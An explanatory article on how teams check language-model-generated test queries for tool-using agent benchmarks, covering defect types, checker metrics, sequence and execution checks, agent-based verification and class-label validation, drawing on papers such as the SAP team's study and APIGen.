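# Checking test queries written by language models before they are used in a benchmark

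## What a generated test query is and what must be true of it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Many of the systems tested now are agents, which are language models that carry out a request by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an invoice and another that changes it. A task for an agent usually starts with a test query, which is a request a user might type. Teams can write these queries by hand or take them from logs, but many now have a language model (the generator) write them. The generator often also supplies the marking key, which gives the type of request and the tools a correct answer should use. Generators make mistakes in both the queries and the marking keys, so before a team reports a score, a checker has to accept or reject each query. The checker may be a rule, a program, another language model or a person.

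### The parts of a query

In *Planning Agents on an Ego-Trip*, Bansal, Sistla and colleagues (2025) at SAP, the business-software company, wanted to measure how well a search method finds the right tools for a request. They had a language model write most of the requests, including this one: "If the transaction date of my expense with report ID R1234 is before 2022 ..."

The query has four parts. The text is the sentence itself, the only part that the system under test receives. The class is the type of request, here "conditional multi-step", one of six that the SAP team uses. The reference sequence lists, in order, the tools that a correct answer should use. Bansal and colleagues do not print it for this query, but presumably it holds a tool that reads an expense and then a tool that updates one. The parameters are the values those tools need to run: R1234 for both steps, and 500 for the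 second. The date is probably not a parameter, because the agent only compares it with what the first tool returns.

If the generator had left the report ID out of the query, a careful agent would ask which expense the user means, and a benchmark that expects an update would penalize the agent. The printed conditional query may have a milder version of this problem because it gives no currency. A sibling query in the same table, in which the user asks to see expense R1234 and then change it to 500, adds "with the currency code USD". The conditional query is incomplete if the update tool requires a currency, but fine if the tool keeps the old one by default. A checker therefore needs the tool's documentation as well as the query text.

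Labeling a query with the wrong class doesn't affect the overall average, but it changes the scores for individual classes. The percentages that Bansal and colleagues report are consistent with a set containing 80 conditional queries and 74 "implicit multi-step" ones, so a single mislabeled query can shift a class score by more than a percentage point.

An error in the reference sequence can make a search method's score too high or too low. If the sequence leaves out the reading tool, a method that finds only the updating tool gets a full score, although an agent with that tool alone could not check the date. If the sequence wrongly names a tool for updating purchase orders, a method that finds the right tools fails. Whether the order of the tools matters depends on the scoring. The SAP team uses CompleteRecall, the share of queries for which every reference tool appears among the top *k*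 search results. This measure does not depend on the tools' order or parameters.

When a benchmark compares an agent's calls with reference calls, the query has to contain enough information to determine the parameters. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used synthetic datasets for tool use and found a request for the weather in "a specific location" that never named the location, although the reference call was for San Francisco. An agent that asked for the location would fail this item, while one that guessed San Francisco would pass.

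Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) state in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. This general condition rules out impossible tasks, which capable agents fail, and tasks with shortcuts, which agents can pass without the capability. One of their examples is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing counted as successful on those requests and scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

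For tool use, Iskander and colleagues divide the condition into six properties. The text should contain every detail the tools need, its requests should belong together, and the available tools should be able to meet them. The reference calls should take their values from the text, cover everything the user asked for, and include nothing unnecessary. A benchmark that reports scores by class needs a seventh property, that the query belongs to its assigned class. A query is defective if its text, class or reference sequence is wrong, so that a good system can lose marks or a bad one can gain them.

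### Why teams generate queries

Benchmark developers use generated test queries mostly because they don't have enough real ones. Bansal and colleagues compared five public benchmarks and found none that combined business tools, dependencies between tools and complex types of request. ToolBench, for example, has 16,464 tools and 126,486 queries, but it doesn't include companies' private tools.

Logs of real use are a limited source of test queries. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, name the two usual obstacles: the logs contain sensitive or proprietary data, or there are too few of them, especially before a product launches. *STELLAR-E*, by Sordo, Du and colleagues at Deutsche Bank (2026), adds regulation and the hours experts would have to spend writing tests by hand.

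Another reason to generate queries is to cover rare cases. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend generated queries for a known failure that is rare in real data. They also warn that such queries cannot show how common the failure is in production. That seems right, since whoever runs the generator decides how many queries of each kind to request. The SAP team partly avoided this problem by taking its single-intent queries (those with one request) from production logs and generating the other five classes to match the distribution of real requests.

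### How the SAP pipeline works

The pipeline of Bansal and colleagues has three stages: find a path through the tools, write queries for it, validate them.

To find paths, the team builds two graphs in which the nodes are tools. The first links two tools when their input parameters are similar enough in meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text). The second is meant to show which tools produce outputs that other tools can take as inputs. The documentation does not give the tools' outputs, so the team uses o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to guess up to three outputs per tool and give each a confidence score. The pipeline then draws an arrow from each tool to any tool that accepts one of its guessed outputs as an input. Finally, the team uses o3-mini to judge whether each resulting sequence makes sense.

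In the second stage, a language model receives a path with descriptions of its tools and writes one query for each of the five generated classes. Two features of the prompt can cause defects. First, the same path is used for all five classes, but a "multi-intent" query is supposed to contain independent requests, and a path in which one tool feeds the next suits that poorly. Second, the prompt asks for realistic input values for "at least one" tool, so a query written for a two-tool path can lack an input the second tool needs. This may be why the currency code was missing.

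The third stage consists of three checks:

- Class validation asks whether the query fits the class on its label.
- Logical sequence verification asks whether the tools work together, with each one's output suiting the next one's input, and whether together they resolve the task.
- Error detection looks for repeated tool references, incomplete requests and parameters that don't go together, and flags such queries for exclusion.

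The team followed the automated checks with a manual review. The finished set has 503 queries over 177 tools. Based on the published percentages, 75 are the real single-intent queries and the other 428 came from the generator.

The queries may be good, but the validation is hard to judge from outside, so readers have to take their quality on trust. Bansal and colleagues do not report how many queries each check rejected, so the final 428 could have come from 500 candidates or 5,000. They also report no measured error rate for any check. The one validation prompt they print is used to judge pairs of tools before any query is generated, and they do not describe what the manual reviewers changed. The dataset was not public when they wrote the paper.

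It is not hard to publish counts of how many generated cases survive each stage of checking. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates test cases from procedure manuals and uses a logic solver to look for conflicts between two separately generated versions of the rules. Its stage-by-stage table adds up to 703 generated cases, of which 297 passed the automatic checks and 285 remained after people reviewed them.

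### Four numbers that describe a checker

An invented example with 100 generated queries shows what a team would need to report. Assume that somebody knows the truth about each query.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of defective queries that the checker rejects: 24 of 30, or 80%.
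- Precision is the share of rejected queries that really are defective: 24 of 32, or 75%.
- Yield is the share of generated queries that survive: 68 of 100, or 68%. With several checks in a row, only queries that pass all of them count.
- The residual defect rate is the share of accepted queries that are still defective: 6 of 68, or about 9%.

Recall and precision here are for finding defective queries, which is also how Iskander and colleagues use the terms. Calculating them for sound queries instead gives different figures from the same table (89% and 91%), so it helps to check which convention an author follows.

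The four numbers are connected. If $d$ is the share of generated queries that are defective, $r$ the recall and $p$ the precision, then

$$\text{yield} = 1 - \frac{d\,r}{p}, \qquad \text{residual defect rate} = \frac{d\,(1-r)}{\text{yield}}.$$

So a good checker does not guarantee a clean benchmark. If a worse generator produces 60 defective queries in 100, and the same checker still catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects the same proportion of sound ones as before, the residual defect rate rises from 9% to about 25%. Precision also rises, to 91%, although the checker is no better. Yield on its own is a poor guide too, because a checker that accepts everything has a yield of 100% and removes nothing.

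*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of tool-use tasks, most of them for training and 200 for testing. A language model judged 9,275 candidates and accepted 5,144, a yield of 55%. Human annotators then reviewed a mix of 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks without knowing which were which. They found 78% of the accepted tasks sound, and 38% of the rejected ones. The residual defect rate was therefore 22%, and the judge's precision in rejecting defective tasks was 62%. If these rates hold across the full pool, the judge accepted roughly 1,130 defective tasks and rejected roughly 2,560, a recall of about 69%.

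These estimates are rough. With only 50 accepted tasks in the sample, a residual defect rate anywhere between 13% and 35% would fit the result. The precision figure may also understate the judge's precision, because the judge could reject a task for being unrealistic or having the wrong difficulty label, and the annotators considered neither when deciding whether a task was "sound". Still, the annotators faulted the recorded answer in 10 of the 50 accepted tasks, even though Lu and colleagues had designed the pipeline to make these answers correct by construction, taking each from the output of a real tool call.

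Recall is the hardest of the four to measure, because somebody has to look at the rejected queries too. Many teams examine only the queries they accepted. For example, *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu et al., 2026) reports that people audited a sample of the accepted items to estimate "residual defect rates". Such an audit shows how clean the benchmark is, but not how many defects the checker caught or how many good queries it rejected.

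### Single queries and the whole set

The discussion so far concerns individual queries. A set of sound queries can still be a bad benchmark if it repeats the same request fifty times or leaves half of the tools untested. Iskander and colleagues left diversity out of their criteria because it is a property of the dataset, not of any single item.

Wang and colleagues showed in an experiment that making a dataset more diverse can make it less valid. They took a dataset of requests for tourist attractions and removed some of the requests for half of the attraction types, which lowered its diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. They then swapped keywords to restore diversity, so that a request for art attractions became one for sporting attractions. Diversity rose to 0.65, but the share of valid items fell from 1.0 to 0.82, because in some conversations the user now requested sporting attractions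 and was then asked whether they preferred museums or concerts. Writing new requests with GPT-4o-mini worked better, giving 0.70 for diversity and 0.99 for validity.

Some pipelines therefore check the set as a whole in a separate step. Sordo and colleagues have a language model score each item, with a pass mark of 8 out of 10, and then drop items that are too similar in meaning to others. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), which aims for a more varied dataset, annotators rated 100 individual queries to check that the variety had not reduced quality.

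Planning coverage before generating queries is easier than fixing gaps afterwards. Husain and Shankar suggest listing the ways requests can differ, such as the type of issue and the customer's mood, and writing out combinations before generating any text. The pipeline in *ToolSense* (2026) draws at least one starting tool from each service domain in the catalogue.

Checks on single queries can then change the planned mix, because they reject some kinds of query more often than others. In Anand and colleagues' data, test cases about aircraft cabin safety fell from 23% of those generated to 15% of those that passed the checks, while test cases about airline customer service rose from 11% to 20%. Without rejection counts for each class, nobody outside SAP can tell whether its three checks shifted the mix of queries similarly.

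## Checking that the steps of a query form a workable sequence

A query that needs several tools is usable only if those tools can run in the order of its reference sequence and do what the user asked. A pipeline can check this by having a language model read the tools' descriptions, by running the calls, or by having an agent attempt the whole task. Reading descriptions takes the least effort and works even where a trial run would change real data, but a description may leave out whatever makes a call fail.

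### Why many pipelines choose the tools first

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that the natural way to write a task, thinking of a request and then working out which tools it needs, covers only a narrow set of tool combinations. They compare against τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The 50 airline tasks in its corrected version use only 30 different tool sequences, with about three calls each. Keren and colleagues instead picked the sequences first and then had a language model write a task around each one. Their 50 airline tasks have 50 different sequences and average 11 calls.

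Choosing the tools first also means the reference sequence exists before the query, so nobody has to work it out from the text afterwards. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* uses the same order, on the grounds that the call and the query then agree better.

Checking the sequence first also saves money, because a pipeline can throw out a bad sequence before paying for a full task. Keren and colleagues spent about $10 per domain on sampling and selecting sequences, and about $2.50 on turning each selected sequence into a finished task. The saving matters because most random sequences fail the check. When they drew airline tools uniformly at random, only 6.7% of the sequences passed as plausible.

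To raise that share, they trained a simple statistical model that draws one tool at a time, based on the two tools before it. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, judges whether each complete sequence could solve a realistic request and, if not, which steps are at fault. The sampler keeps separate counts for accepted and rejected sequences. With the settings they used, the chance of drawing tool $t$ after the pair of tools $c$ is

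$$P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)}\right)^{T}$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the share of cases in accepted sequences in which $t$ followed $c$. $S^{-}$ is the same share for the faulty steps in rejected sequences. A little smoothing gives unseen combinations a nonzero probability. The exponent $T$ starts at 3 and falls towards 1, so the sampler relies heavily on the counts early in training and explores more later. After 3,000 rounds, 86.7% of its sequences passed as plausible.

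The percentages could come from a sample of only 30 sequences. The judge also appears to be the one whose verdicts trained the sampler, so the result mostly measures how well the sampler has learned those verdicts. If Gemini-3-Flash wrongly accepts some kind of sequence, training makes the sampler produce that kind more often.

Asking a strong language model for sequences directly seems to give less variety than using the trained sampler. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, produced 56 different airline sequences in 100 attempts, while the sampler produced 68 at the same lengths. But Keren and colleagues did not compare how many of these were plausible, and GPT-6 Luna may well have done better on that measure.

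The main drawback of starting from the tools is that some of the resulting requests make little sense. In one of the shop tasks that Keren and colleagues print, the customer asks for the list of product categories, asks again to make sure of not having missed anything, and then asks a third time, claiming to have closed the last list by accident. Presumably the sequence contained that tool three times and the language model generated reasons for the repeats. Pointless lookups do little harm in τ²-Bench, where the score depends only on the final state of the database. They would matter under the SAP team's CompleteRecall, because a search method that missed an unneeded lookup tool would fail the whole query.

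### How the SAP team links its tools

Bansal and colleagues also start from the tools. One of their two graphs links tools with similar inputs, which they take to suggest either "potential sequential usage or shared functional behavior". Similar inputs are weak evidence that one tool should follow the other. A weather tool and a hotel search might both take a place and a date, but neither needs the other's result. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* gives this pair as an example of tools that can run in parallel, and its method treats similar inputs as a sign of parallel use.

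The other graph links a tool's guessed outputs to another tool's inputs, which is the right kind of evidence for a sequence if the guesses are right. The prompt for guessing outputs instructs o3-mini to choose from a fixed list of parameters, leave out any with a confidence score below 0.5, and put precision ahead of recall. This seems sensible, since a missed output only removes a possible path, while a wrong one creates a path that can't work.

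Errors still build up along a path. On the prompt's scale, scores from 0.70 to 0.89 are for outputs that the description implies but does not state. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of being right, a three-tool path with two such links would be sound about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The SAP team therefore has o3-mini judge the sequences as well. Under the prompt, a pair of tools passes only if the first has to finish before the second can logically happen, and the second builds on the first one's result or on the state it created. Pairs with unrelated purposes fail. The model returns true or false, with a short explanation and an example of use.

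As printed, though, this prompt could hardly have worked. It refers to two tools but gives the name, description and inputs of only one. It also ends with instructions left over from the prompt for guessing outputs: choose only from the list of available parameters, and return an empty list if no output parameters are likely. A model that followed them would return a list where the pipeline expects a verdict. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix, and the team may have run a correct version, but anyone who wants to reuse the check will have to fix the prompt first.

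### Pairs of steps and whole chains

Even a working check on pairs can miss a defect in a longer chain. Suppose a company's system locks an expense report as soon as an employee submits it, and a generator writes the query "Submit expense report R1234 for approval, check its approval status, then change the amount to 500." The reference sequence has three tools, in that order.

- Submit the report, then check its status: this pair passes, because a report has no approval status until somebody submits it.
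- Check the status, then change the amount: this pair passes too, because it makes sense to find out whether a report is still open before changing it.
- Submit, check, change: the chain fails, because submitting the report locks it and the amount can no longer change.

The tools are right, but they are in the wrong order. The request would work if the user changed the amount before submitting the report. This defect would not affect the SAP team's benchmark, because its measure ignores order. In a benchmark where an agent has to carry out the request, the task would be impossible.

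A checker could catch this defect by also comparing steps that are not neighbours, in this case submitting and changing. But some chains fail even though every pair of steps works. For example, a $100 gift card covers any two $40 purchases, but not three. To find that problem, a checker has to look at the whole chain with its actual values.

The sampler that Keren and colleagues built has a similar limitation, because it looks back only two tools. It can learn not to change a reservation right after cancelling it, but it can't learn this if two lookups come in between. To compensate, they have Gemini-3-Flash judge the complete list of tool names, both during training and when they pick the final sequences. To pick those, they group 2,000 sampled sequences by similarity and take the most central sequence of each group. If Gemini-3-Flash rejects that sequence, the pipeline moves on to the next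 closest one in the group. This check covers the whole sequence but not the parameter values, which don't exist yet, so it would miss the gift card problem.

Values that fit together are hard to choose one step at a time. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that varying the values for every tool in a multi-tool query produced too many implausible combinations. The final method varies the values for only one tool and has a language model fill in all the others in a single step.

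Bansal and colleagues describe a later check on whole sequences, which might catch a problem like the locked report, but it is hard to tell without the check's prompt.

### Whether one step needs another

If no tool in a workable sequence needs another tool's output, the calls can run in any order or all at once. A benchmark that scores the order of calls could then penalize a good agent for running them in parallel. To check for this, a reviewer can hide the results of the earlier tools and try to fill in each later tool's required parameters from the query alone. If this works for every tool after the first, no data has to pass between the steps.

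The SAP team's "explicit multi-step" query, which asks to see expense R1234 and then change its amount to 500 USD, seems to fail this test because it already contains everything the update is likely to need. *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pipeline that makes training tasks for agents, gives an example that passes. A user asks for the ticker symbol of a company called Synex Solutions and the latest details of its stock. The tool for stock details needs the symbol, which the agent can get only from the previous tool.

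The model that writes the query can remove such a dependence by accident. In another example from Fang and colleagues, the reference calls look up the zip codes of two towns, use them to estimate the distance, and then check whether the car can drive 630 miles, presumably the distance the earlier call returned. But in the query the user asks, "can I complete the trip with 630 miles of fuel?" An agent can now make the last call without estimating the distance. The number also now refers to the range of the car instead of the length of the trip. An agent that understood the request would compare the estimated distance with 630 miles, but the reference call does not do this. Fang and colleagues give this as an example of a generated task that preserves the original chain of calls.

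On its own, the test would reject too many queries, because steps can depend on each other without passing any data. In the expense report example, the user supplies the report number and the new amount, so the agent can fill in every call from the query, but the task is only possible if the steps happen in the right order. Similarly, the SAP team's conditional query about the transaction date contains both values for the update, but the agent has to read the date first.

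Before treating two steps as independent, a checker should also confirm that the earlier step doesn't change anything the later one relies on, and that the query doesn't make the later step conditional on the earlier one's result. A program can do much of the parameter test by searching the query for the values in the reference calls. The other two checks usually need a language model or a person.

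### Running the calls

Descriptions can be wrong or incomplete, so some pipelines also run the reference calls. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, did this on a large scale at Salesforce to produce training data. They started from the tools in ToolBench, kept the 3,539 that had usable documentation and responded without errors, and added 134 Python functions. Language models then wrote queries together with reference calls, and each item went through three stages:

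- Format: the output has to parse correctly, and the calls may use only tools and arguments that exist.
- Execution: the pipeline runs the calls and discards the item if they fail, for example because of a timeout, a wrong data type or a missing argument.
- Meaning: another language model reads the query, the calls and the results, and decides whether they fit together. It should reject an item if, for instance, the user makes two requests and the calls deal with only one.

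Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 items from each of four generators.

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 (38%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

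(The row for Mixtral-8x7B adds up to only 39,000, and the paper does not explain the missing 1,000.)

These generators are long out of date, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the table is still useful for understanding the stages. Execution removed more items than any other stage for three of the four generators, but many items that ran without an error still failed on meaning. The share was 6% for DeepSeek-V2 and between 21% and 34% for the other three.

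Some defects got past all three stages. Liu and colleagues released about 60,000 items from the two stronger generators and had three people inspect 600 of them. The inspectors found problems in 28, or about 5%, such as inaccurate parameter values and more calls than the query needed, neither of which necessarily stops the calls from running.

A successful run shows only that the tools accept the calls and their values, not that the user asked for them. Liu and colleagues explain their data format with an item in which the user asks for the weather in Palo Alto and the reference call requests Celsius, which the query never mentions. The call works, but an agent that chose Fahrenheit could lose marks. A run also can't show that the steps depend on each other, or that a different sequence wouldn't work just as well. In *APIGen*, the execution stage never tested a true sequence, because the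 dataset contains only single calls and calls that can run in parallel.

A failed run can be misleading too. A server problem may cause a timeout, in which case the pipeline discards a sound query. A call can also fail because of the data at that moment. For example, a tool that pays a bill will fail if the account is empty, even if nothing is wrong with the query.

Fang and colleagues deal with this by running whole sequences in a simulated environment with its own files, accounts and balances. Their pipeline plans a sequence of tools, fills in the values and runs the calls before writing the final queries. When a call fails, a language model can change the starting state, for example by opening a closed stock market or adding money to an account. The pipeline also blocks the tools that failed and plans a new sequence, with up to three attempts in total. The same sequence may therefore work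 from one starting state and fail from another, so a benchmark has to store the starting state with the query.

Each finished item then has to pass fixed checks. The pipeline runs all the reference calls again from a fresh copy of the starting state, confirms that the agent will have the tools it needs, and rejects very long parameter values. If the item passes, a language model judges it on five criteria, including whether each query matches its calls and whether the conversation stays coherent from turn to turn.

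About 63% of items passed this judge. When Fang and colleagues left out the step in which a language model rewrites all the queries in a conversation together, the pass rate dropped to about 12%. The calls had already run successfully in both versions, so if the judge is reliable, the drop came from the wording of the queries, which execution can't check.

Bad wording is easier to repair when the calls already work. If the judge rejects an item, another model determines whether the fault is in the query or in the calls. The pipeline rewrites a faulty query once and submits it to the judge again, but it drops any item with faulty calls. The whole process takes 9 to 15 language-model calls, even for a basic item that goes through without problems.

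The simulated environment also takes a lot of work to build. Fang and colleagues built theirs from Python objects whose state they can read and change, and they note that the method does not yet extend to remote tools whose internal state is hidden. A company like SAP would probably have to build a test copy of its business systems before it could run generated updates safely.

Some recent pipelines don't run the tools. *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to confirm that each tool exists, that every required parameter appears exactly once, and that the assistant's statements match the tools' results. GPT-4o then scores each dialogue, and people review the about 5% that break a rule or score below 0.75. Xu and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of dialogues still contained errors after the automated checks, and that over 80% of those errors came from extracting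 parameter values. If so, fewer than 1% of dialogues had the wrong tool or misread the user's intent.

That would be an excellent result, but they give no sample size for it. The tools' results also appear to be simulated, so a sequence could pass even if the real tools would reject it. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their data does not fully cover "tightly coupled tool sequences", where running the calls would help most.

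### Having an agent attempt the task

Running the reference calls shows that the target state is reachable, but not that an agent could reach it from what the user says. Keren and colleagues therefore also test each task with an agent. Their pipeline first applies fixed rules to confirm that the arguments are complete, the records exist and the reference calls run. A language model then compares the task with the company's policy. If the task passes both checks, a verifier agent built on Gemini-3-Flash talks to the simulated user and tries to bring the database into the target state.

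Keren and colleagues give the agent the reference calls in shuffled order, with some of the values masked. If the agent had the complete calls in order, it could copy them and ignore the user, but without hints it might fail a good task because the task is hard. At the setting they report, the pipeline masks 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up, so a call with up to three arguments loses one value and a call with four loses two. The agent gets two attempts to recover the order and the missing values from the conversation.

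If the agent succeeds, the task is possible. This is good evidence against some serious defects, such as a request that the company's system will always refuse. It is weaker evidence that the user's instructions are complete, because the hints still contain many of the values. For example, if the instructions don't say how many bags the customer wants to add and that number isn't masked, the verifier agent can take it from the hints and pass a task that an agent without hints could only guess at. Success also doesn't rule out that a different final state would satisfy the user equally well.

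If the agent fails, the task may still be fine, since the agent or the simulated user may have made a mistake. Keren and colleagues measured how often this happens by using the original τ²-Bench tasks, some of which other researchers had later corrected. They counted a task as sound if the corrected version left it unchanged, and as defective if the correction changed an action or rewrote much of the instructions. They left out tasks with minor fixes. Their precision and recall are for finding sound tasks (1.0 and 0.75 for the airline, 0.97 and 0.83 for the shop). The equivalent figures for finding defective tasks are roughly these:

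| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Defective tasks | 8 of 50 | 9 of 86 |
| Recall | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Precision | about 43% | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Residual defect rate | 0% | 2 of 66 (3%) |

The verifier agent let very few defective tasks through, but more than half of the tasks it failed were sound. Losing that many is acceptable when a replacement costs a few dollars. The losses are probably not random, though, which is a bigger worry. A capable agent is more likely to fail a sound task if the task is difficult, so the check will tend to remove difficult tasks and keep those that Gemini-3-Flash can manage with hints. Keren and colleagues later rewrite the tasks to make them harder, but they run the check again on the new versions. If a harder version keeps failing, the pipeline uses a milder rewrite or the original task.

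The recall figures are based on only 17 defective tasks, eight of them airline tasks. A checker that catches 70% of defects would still catch all eight about one time in 17.

Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes is "almost certainly valid". This seems too strong for newly generated tasks, which may be defective more often than the tasks in this test. Only about one in ten of the shop tasks was defective. If half of a newly generated batch were defective and the agent performed as it did on the shop tasks, about 21% of the accepted tasks would be defective. Keren and colleagues do not report how many of their generated tasks failed the check, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

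They did read the 15 of the 278 finished tasks that none of the tested agents had solved, and found all 15 sound, so probably few impossible tasks got through. But this check doesn't show how many of the other 263 tasks have incomplete instructions that at least one agent filled in with a lucky guess.

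## Checking that a query belongs to its assigned class

A query whose steps work can still have the wrong class label. The label usually records what the generator was asked to write, which may differ from what it wrote. Bansal and colleagues prompt the generator for one query per class and take the labels from the prompt. In the same prompt, they tell the generator to verify that each query reflects its class and doesn't overlap with the others. This is a weak safeguard, because a model that misunderstood a class while writing will probably misunderstand it again while checking.

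### Turning the six definitions into questions

The SAP team defines its classes as follows:

- A single-intent query makes one request, with no further steps, conditions or dependencies.
- A multi-intent query makes several independent requests, which the system can handle in any order or in parallel.
- An explicit multi-step query asks for several actions and clearly states how they depend on each other, so the order is fixed.
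- An implicit multi-step query also needs several actions, but the system has to infer the missing steps before it can do the main task.
- A conditional multi-step query states a condition that must hold before the system acts.
- An "information retrieval + multi-intent" query combines a general question with a personal request. According to the generator's prompt, the question should be about rules, definitions or external facts. The prompt's example asks what a spot award is and then asks to see the user's own.

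These definitions overlap. "If my leave is approved, book my flight and tell my manager" states a condition but also makes two requests, and the SAP team doesn't say which class should win. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, faced the same problem when they sorted errors in mathematical statements into 28 types. They settled it with a strict order of priority, in which a specific type of error beats a general one. A checker for the SAP classes could do something similar by asking four questions in a fixed order:

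1. Does the query make an action depend on a stated condition? If so, it is conditional multi-step.
2. Does it combine a general knowledge question with a request about the user's own data or tasks? If so, it is information retrieval + multi-intent.
3. Does one step have to come before another for the result to be right? If not, the query is single-intent if it makes one request and multi-intent if it makes several.
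4. Does the text state this order or dependence? If so, the query is explicit multi-step, and otherwise it is implicit.

The third question is the hardest, and answering it requires the test for dependence between steps described earlier. The questions might work just as well in another order, as long as the generator, the checker and the human reviewers all use the same one.

### The five published examples

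Bansal and colleagues print one example for each generated class. The table applies the four questions to these examples. The answers are only one reading of the text, and the tools' documentation could change some of them.

| Published class | What the user wants | Class according to the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional multi-step | Change an expense if its date is before 2022 | Conditional multi-step |
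| Explicit multi-step | See an expense, then change its amount | Explicit multi-step |
| Multi-intent | Learn a manager's hire date, then his department | Multi-intent, despite the wording |
| Implicit multi-step | Change the amount of an expense | Implicit multi-step or single-intent |
| Information retrieval + multi-intent | Learn the stock status, then adjust allocation profiles to match | Explicit multi-step |

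The explicit and multi-intent examples have almost the same wording, since both ask the system to show something "and then" do something else. The order matters in the explicit example, because if the system changed the expense first, the user would see the new amount instead of the old one. It makes no difference in the multi-intent example, because looking up a hire date doesn't affect which department someone belongs to. Both labels are therefore defensible, but a reader who went by the words "and then" would call both queries explicit.

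The implicit example is a request to change expense R1234 to 500. If the update tool requires something that the query doesn't provide, such as an internal item number, the system has to look it up first, and the implicit label is correct. If the tool requires only the report ID and the amount, this is a single-intent query. The generator started from a path with several tools, but the query it wrote may not need them all.

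The last example is the most doubtful. The stock status is live company data, not a rule, definition or external fact. The second request also depends on the first, because the user wants the profiles adjusted "based on the stock information". The generator's prompt uses the same construction in its example of an explicit multi-step query, where the system should send Jan an award with a budget "based on his career level". The combined class has "multi-intent" in its name, and the team defines multi-intent requests as independent, although the combined class's own definition also mentions "broad information requests" and does not explicitly require its two parts to be independent.

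Bansal and colleagues report that their graph-based search does worse than the hybrid baseline on the combined class. With ten search results per query, their percentages correspond to 68 of 78 queries correct for the graph method and 71 for the baseline. The difference would disappear if three of the queries that only the baseline got right belonged in another class.

### Surface rules

The easiest check is a program that searches the text for certain words. Under the rules in the SAP prompt, a query in the implicit multi-step class must not include sequencing phrases, an "and" or "also" that joins distinct tasks, or an "if" construction. A program can easily find "then", "also" and "if", but "and" is harder to check because it doesn't always join tasks. For example, "show the budget for travel and training" contains only one task. A reasonable compromise is to flag any "and" followed by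 a verb for a later check.

Such rules can detect when an implicit query breaks its format, but not whether it has a hidden step. They also work poorly for the other classes. The prompt's example of an explicit query has no "then", while the published multi-intent query does. "Can you check if my leave was approved?" contains an "if" but no condition.

A correctly formatted label can also be wrong. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. Its main experiment includes 297 fixed two-part tasks, with each part labeled by the skill it needs, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. All 297 tasks passed automated checks of data structure and label coverage, but a second model then flagged 54 of them (18%), objecting to 57 of the 594 parts. Wang used the flags to guide manual review and left the task set unchanged, so the 18% is not a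 confirmed error rate.

### Asking a model whether the label fits

A language model can check meaning. The simplest way is to show it the item and the label and ask whether they match. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) uses a careful version of this method, called a realization check. The benchmark tests how well language models can judge an assistant's use of the information it has about a user. Each of its 403 scenarios has a good response and a response with one deliberate error, which belongs to one of nine types. A generator writes the faulty response to fit an assigned error type, so the response may not match its label, just as a query may not match its assigned class.

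The check has three steps:

- Fixed rules reject a response that asks for clarification, repeats the good response, corrects itself partway, reveals the instructions or drifts off topic.
- A language model receives both responses, the intended error and a description of what must be visible in the text. For a "complete omission", the response must show no trace of the user's preference. For "underweighting", it must mention the preference and then recommend something that violates it.
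- If the response fails, the generator tries again with the model's reason as feedback, up to three times.

The second step could be adapted to the SAP classes by giving each class an observable test. For an implicit multi-step query, for example, the model would have to name a tool that the system needs but the user didn't ask for. If it can't, the query fails.

Two people then read 100 of the faulty responses and confirmed the intended error in 88. The rate varied a lot by type. They confirmed all 12 partial omissions, but only 8 of 12 "explicit violations" and 7 of 10 cases of "scope leakage", in which the assistant applies a preference outside the situation it belongs to. Explicit violations may be hard to tell apart from complete omissions because a response that ignores a user's constraint will often break it too. Liu and colleagues corrected the 12 failures, but if the other 303 scenarios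 had the same error rate, about 36 of them would have the wrong label.

### Relabelling without the intended class

In the realization check, the model and the two people were told which error to look for. This makes it easy to agree with the label, especially when an item could belong to two classes. Blind relabelling is a stricter method, in which a model receives the query, the tool documentation and all the class definitions, but not the intended class. It chooses a class, and a program compares that choice with the label.

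Another part of the same study suggests how much the label influences people. Two new readers saw the good and faulty responses from the same 100 scenarios, after the corrections, without knowing which were which. They judged whether each response used the user's information correctly, too little or too much. Forty of the faulty responses were meant to use information that the assistant should have ignored. The first pair of readers, who knew the intended error, had confirmed 35 of these even before the corrections. One of the blind readers recognized only 25, and the other only 20.

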